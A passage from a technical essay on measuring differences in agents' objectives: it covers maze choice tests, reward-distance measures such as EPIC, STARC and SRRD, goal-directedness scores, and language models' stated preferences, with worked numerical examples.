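An object that leads by 400 points should win about 91% of the time. The scores predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, but a preference of 51 to 49 counts as much in this figure as one of 99 to 1. With 100 runs, a measured share can easily be off by 5 percentage points, so even perfect scores would mispredict the measured favourite in some near-ties.

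The scores also reflected how the agents had been trained. Agents generalised more by shape than by colour, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young modelled this by giving each feature a salience and letting training on one object raise the value of others that share its features. The model squares the saliences, so if shape is twice as salient as colour, training on a red cross gives a black cross 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring 1/5.

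They compare each table with their model's prediction, using KL and, as a check, total variation. A natural extension is to compare two agents' tables, by taking the total variation between their three shares for each pair of objects and averaging over the pairs. The result depends on which objects are on the list, much as an action distance depends on its reference states. It also mixes preference with competence, as three invented agents show:

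| Agent | Reaches A first | Reaches B first | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Y | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Z | 10% | 80% | 10% |

X and Z have opposite preferences and are 0.70 apart. X and Y both favour A over B by eight to one when they reach either, but they are still 0.45 apart because Y fails to reach either more often. Brown and Young include "neither" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so their scores can separate preferences from failures. A leads B by 361 points for both X and Y, but A's score is 361 for X and −55 for Y. A measure of objectives should compare the leads and report the failures separately.

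Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so we can't tell from their data whether a gap between two tables comes from a difference in training or just from the choice of seed.

### The coin against the wall

The same test works for case D. Suppose each level starts at a junction, with the coin at the end of one corridor and the wall at the end of the other. The corridors need to be separate because an agent heading for the wall could otherwise pick up the coin by accident, as happened in CoinRun. In 100 runs each (the numbers are invented), the coin-seeker takes the coin 95 times, the wall-seeker 10 times, and another coin-seeker with a different gait 94 times.

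If two agents take the coin in shares p and q of n runs each, the standard error of the gap is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

| Pair | Gap in coin-taking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker and wall-seeker | 0.85 | 0.037 |
| Coin-seeker and coin-seeker with another gait | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Wall-seeker and coin-seeker with another gait | 0.84 | 0.038 |

The gap between the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker is 23 times its standard error, while the gap between the two coin-seekers is a third of its standard error. Any threshold between about 0.1 and 0.8 would distinguish the difference in objective from the difference in gait. No threshold on the distance between the agents' positions could do this, because that distance depended on where the experimenter put the coin. The choice test records only which goal the agent reaches, so corridor length and gait don't affect the result as long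 as the agents can walk the whole way.

The small gap doesn't prove that the two coin-seekers have identical preferences. The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.05 to 0.07, so one could still favour the coin slightly more. More runs would narrow this interval, but they wouldn't reveal a preference between options the test never offers, such as blue and grey walls.

Testing the agent on levels that contain only one of the goals also helps. If an agent never reaches the coin even when the level has no other goal, its failure to choose the coin at the junction is weak evidence about its objective.

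### A habit of turning right

Suppose another agent ignores both goals and always turns right. If the coin is always on the left, this agent never takes it and seems to seek the wall every time. Swapping the positions in half of the levels reveals the habit, because the agent takes the coin whenever it is on the right and never when it is on the left. It therefore takes the coin in 50% of levels, which correctly shows no preference between the two goals.

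Averages are less reliable when an agent has both a preference and a habit. Here are two agents that favour the coin equally, although one also tends to turn right:

| Agent | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Tends to turn right | 95% | 27% | 61% |

The averages differ by 12 percentage points because of the habit alone. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are 1 and 1 for the agent without a habit and 3 and −1 for the other, so both agents average 1. Averaging log-odds removes the habit completely here because the example assumes that preference and habit add on that scale. Randomising positions, as Brown and Young do, balances left and right over many runs, but a habit can still make a preference look weaker.

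The agent's goal could also be to move right. This objective fitted the original CoinRun agent, but a choice between coin and wall does not account for it. To distinguish this goal from a habit of moving right, we could block the right-hand corridor and open a detour that first leads left. An agent whose goal is to get further right should take the detour if it can plan, while one with only a habit would keep walking into the barrier.

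### EPIC: comparing reward functions

Choice tests require someone to think of the goals in advance. Another approach is to infer a reward function for each agent and measure the distance between the two functions.

Comparing rewards can reveal differences that don't show in behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

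Subtracting one reward function from the other would not be a good measure, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policies. The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), therefore first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

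Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping changes both the reward for a move from s to s′ and the average rewards for moves that start in s and in s′, and these changes cancel.

The corridor's original reward and its shaped version, with potential 2 in the left cell, show how this works. With γ = 0.5 and all cells equally likely, the calculation for stepping from the middle to the left cell is:

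| Term | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this move | 0 | 1 |
| Plus half the average for moves that start in the left cell | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Minus the average for moves that start in the middle cell | 0 | −1/3 |
| Minus half the average for all moves | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Total | 1/6 | 1/6 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, the coverage distribution. The distance is

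√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Correlation ignores units, so doubling a reward has no effect.

If all moves count equally, the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0. A reward for the right end only is 0.5 from the original and 0.87 from a reward for the left end only. "Always right" is optimal for both the original reward and the reward for the right end only, so EPIC can distinguish objectives that can produce exactly the same behaviour. However, someone must first supply the rewards.

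Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If π and π′ are optimal for R and R′, then by R's own standard π′ loses at most

16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC(R, R′) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward under the coverage distribution. K is how many times more often the optimal policies may make a move than the coverage distribution does. The guarantee holds even in environments with different transition probabilities, but it is loose. If rewards lie between −M and M, two returns can never differ by more than 2M/(1 − γ). When ‖R‖ is close to M, the bound improves on this only for distances below 1/(8K). In the corridor, "always right" eventually repeats one of 18 equally weighted moves forever, so K is 18 and the distance would have to be below 0.007.

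The 18 moves include jumps between the two ends, which the robot can't make. Gleave and colleagues include such moves deliberately, since they may become possible in another environment. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate on moves missing from its training data. That paper's distance, DARD, therefore averages over moves that are closer to what the environment allows.

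### STARC: comparing how rewards rank policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also take account of what the environment allows. One of their standard forms is

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and E averages over the next state. The result says how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow the fixed policy. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

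With the random policy in the corridor, both actions in the middle cell score 0 under the original reward. Under the reward for the right end only, stepping right scores 0.33 and stepping left scores −0.33. The straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards is 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 2.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which requires more than sharing a best policy. The ranking can depend on the transition probabilities, so the distance can too. In the earlier example with two rooms, the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero when the agent lands in each room half the time, but not when the odds are nine to one. The EPIC distance is above zero at any odds. STARC therefore suits comparisons in a known environment, while EPIC is safer when the transition probabilities may change.

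Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two reward functions, R and R′, bounds regret from above and below. When an optimiser switches to a policy whose return under R′ is at least as high, it may lose return under R. The largest possible loss, as a share of R's full range of returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound doesn't scale with the range of returns.

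They also generated 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random environments and compared each distance with the regret from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Changing the norms used to scale and compare EPIC's standardised rewards reduced its correlation to 0.052.

Sampling error was large on a simulated robot arm. The true distance between the task's reward and a shaped copy is zero, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the task's reward. The order is right, but a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly classify equivalent rewards as different.

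In case D, a reward for the coin and a reward for the wall agree on every move in the training levels, so the comparison must include levels where the coin is elsewhere. The inferred rewards must also be accurate in those levels.

### Rewards inferred from recorded runs

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) fitted rewards to agents' recorded runs and then compared the rewards. Missing data is a problem for EPIC even in small environments. A 10×10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and next states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance, SRRD, whose standard form relies more on moves the data are likely to contain.

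Researchers tested SRRD by fitting rewards to separate sets of runs by each agent. A program then predicted which agent a new reward came from, based on the most similar known rewards. They repeated this in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, using three methods for inferring rewards, as well as hand-written rewards or game scores. With SRRD, the program was right between 50% and 94% of the time, and it was significantly more accurate than with EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source.

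However, these results don't show that the distance measures objectives. The agents differed in their policies, and a distance scores well on the test if it tells them apart for any reason. If a trotting agent and a pacing agent share the single objective of walking fast, a measure of objectives should treat them as the same, but this test would count that as an error. Similarly, chess players can be identified by their style even though they all want to win.

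Reward inference can make style look like an objective. Many methods search for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour more probable than the alternatives. If a robot trots, a reward with a bonus for trotting positions predicts its behaviour better than a reward for speed alone, so these methods tend to add the bonus.

### Separating a shared task from individual strategies

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, tried to separate the two. Their method, multi-strategy reward distillation, models the reward of demonstrator i as

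Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ Sᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that all demonstrators share, Sᵢ is an individual strategy reward and αᵢ sets its weight. The method trains an imitating policy for each strategy, while a classifier built from Rᵢ learns to tell the imitations from the demonstrations. A penalty on the size of Sᵢ encourages the method to put whatever the demonstrators have in common into R₀.

Chen and colleagues tested it on 20 ways of balancing a pendulum and two ways of moving a simulated one-legged robot forward, hopping and crawling. The table gives the correlation between the inferred task reward and the true one. The baseline fits a single reward to all the demonstrations.

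| Task | Shared and individual rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| One-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The individual rewards were less accurate, but for the pendulum their average correlation with the true strategy bonuses was still 0.78, compared with 0.64 for rewards fitted to each strategy separately. In a table tennis task with a real robot, people guided the robot's arm through three kinds of stroke. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls. It returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke.

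The simulated tests favoured the method, because the researchers produced the demonstrations by adding a variety bonus to the task reward, and the method assumes a sum of the same form. The method also assumes that every demonstrator performs the shared task almost optimally and that someone has labelled each demonstration with its strategy. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) calls the need for labels a strong assumption.

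The larger problem for comparing objectives is that the method assumes a shared task. A coin-seeker might value the coin at 1 and the wall at 0, and a wall-seeker the reverse. One split with the smallest possible individual parts gives both agents a shared reward of 0.5 for the coin and 0.5 for the wall, with individual parts of plus or minus 0.5. The agents are then modelled as having the same task and different strategies, although neither wants both things. The method can help find the common goal of people who are known to share one, but it can't test whether they do.

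### Judging an inferred reward by its consequences

A simpler way to compare two rewards is to see how well acting on one does by the standard of the other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to measure error when a program infers the preferences of someone who is still learning, such as a viewer exploring film genres. The best-response distance is the return lost, under the true reward, by choosing what is best under the inferred reward. The error for a series of guesses is the sum of these losses.

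This distance isn't symmetric. Suppose two films are worth 1 and 0.9 to one viewer, and 0 and 1 to another. The first viewer loses only 0.1 by watching the second viewer's favourite, but the second loses 1 by watching the first's. The distance also ignores everything below a shared top choice, so the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are at distance zero as long as A is available.

How much an observer can learn depends on how the viewer chooses. In one model, the only assumption is that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. Then guessing that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite keeps the best-response distance small. But someone who ends up watching only thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies or westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward for every viewer who fits this model.

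In another model, the viewer still sometimes picks a worse option after learning the rewards, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The observer can then use the choice frequencies to infer how much better one option is than another, which makes a guarantee for the full reward possible. If the viewer picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1 when β = 1 but 0.5 when β = 2. Two viewers with the same preferences but different β could therefore appear to have preferences of different strengths if the observer doesn't know β.

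If the rewards are already known, no inference is necessary. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define objective heterogeneity as a difference between two agents' reward functions, and policy heterogeneity as a difference in how they act on what they observe (or in what they can observe or do). They measure both with one formula:

d = ∫ D(Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x)) p(x) dx,

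where F is the reward function or the policy, x is its input, p(x) says how much weight each input has, and D is a distance between distributions.

This separation is useful when a team's designer has assigned the rewards, because it shows whether agents with the same reward act differently. But objective heterogeneity compares the rewards the agents were given, not the goals they learned. The agents in case D could have trained on the same reward, and their objective heterogeneity would then be zero. The formula would also find a difference between the corridor's original and shaped rewards, because it doesn't convert them to a standard form first.

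### How well a goal predicts an agent

One can measure how well a particular goal explains what an agent does without inferring a complete reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict it.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, begins with a candidate utility function U. For every level of success at U that is possible, it finds the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence and have no other tendencies. The score of policy π is

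MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log m(a|s) − log 1/n)],

where the maximum is over those policies m, the sum is over π's decisions, E averages over what π does, and n is the number of available actions. The score says how much better the goal predicts the agent than random guessing does.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

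The score doesn't change if all utilities double, and it is zero if the agent acts completely at random or can't affect what U measures. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions (it is 6.9 for ten choices between two actions), so agents are easiest to compare on the same task.

The invented agents at the junction can be scored in the same way, taking "wants the coin" as the candidate goal and assuming that the coin is equally often on either side:

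| Agent | Takes the coin | Score | Score with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 95% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Coin-seeker with another gait | 94% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Wall-seeker | 10% | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Always turns right | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The wall-seeker scores 0.37 because the measure also gives high scores to agents that reliably avoid the goal, since their behaviour isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, as the last column does. With only two outcomes, the sign is needed to tell an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the wall.

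The agent that always turns right correctly scores zero. If the coin were always on the left, however, the same agent would score the maximum of 0.69 without the sign, because it would behave exactly as expected of an agent that avoids coins.

The measure can also compare a whole class of candidate goals and keep the best one, so nobody has to guess the exact utility function. But the class must be limited. If it includes, for every agent, a utility function that rewards exactly what that agent does, then any agent that never acts randomly can get the maximum score. With gaits, a utility function over the robot's final position gives the same value whether the robot trots or paces, but one over foot positions could predict the trot very well and make trotting look like a goal. Someone has to decide which outcomes can count as goals, and that decision largely determines whether the gaits in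 case C differ in objective or only in style.

### Language models' stated preferences

A choice test for language models doesn't need a maze, because the models can answer questions about what they prefer. Brown and Young relate their work to *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues analysed the preferences language models express over hypothetical scenarios and tried to infer the values behind them. The scoring formula for coloured shapes can also be applied to such answers, and the scores compared between models.

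Fitting scores to a model's choices doesn't guarantee that its preferences are stable. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will seem to have strong preferences if every question appears in only one order. If every question appears in both orders, it will choose each option half the time, like an indifferent model. Recording the choices separately for each order distinguishes the two models, as it does for the agent that always turns right.

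The wording of the question can matter too. Suppose one model chooses scenario A over scenario B 80% of the time and another chooses it 65% of the time. If rephrasing the question lowers the first model's share to 62%, the change in wording has moved its answers by 18 points, more than the 15-point gap between the two models. The distance between one model's answers to different phrasings is therefore a useful baseline, like the distance between training runs that differ only in their seeds.

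A forced choice also hides indifference, because the model has to pick something even if it prefers neither option. In the mazes, an agent shows its preference by going to an object, while a language model only describes what it would choose. One could check whether the model acts on its stated choice by giving it a task with real tools in which the same two outcomes conflict.
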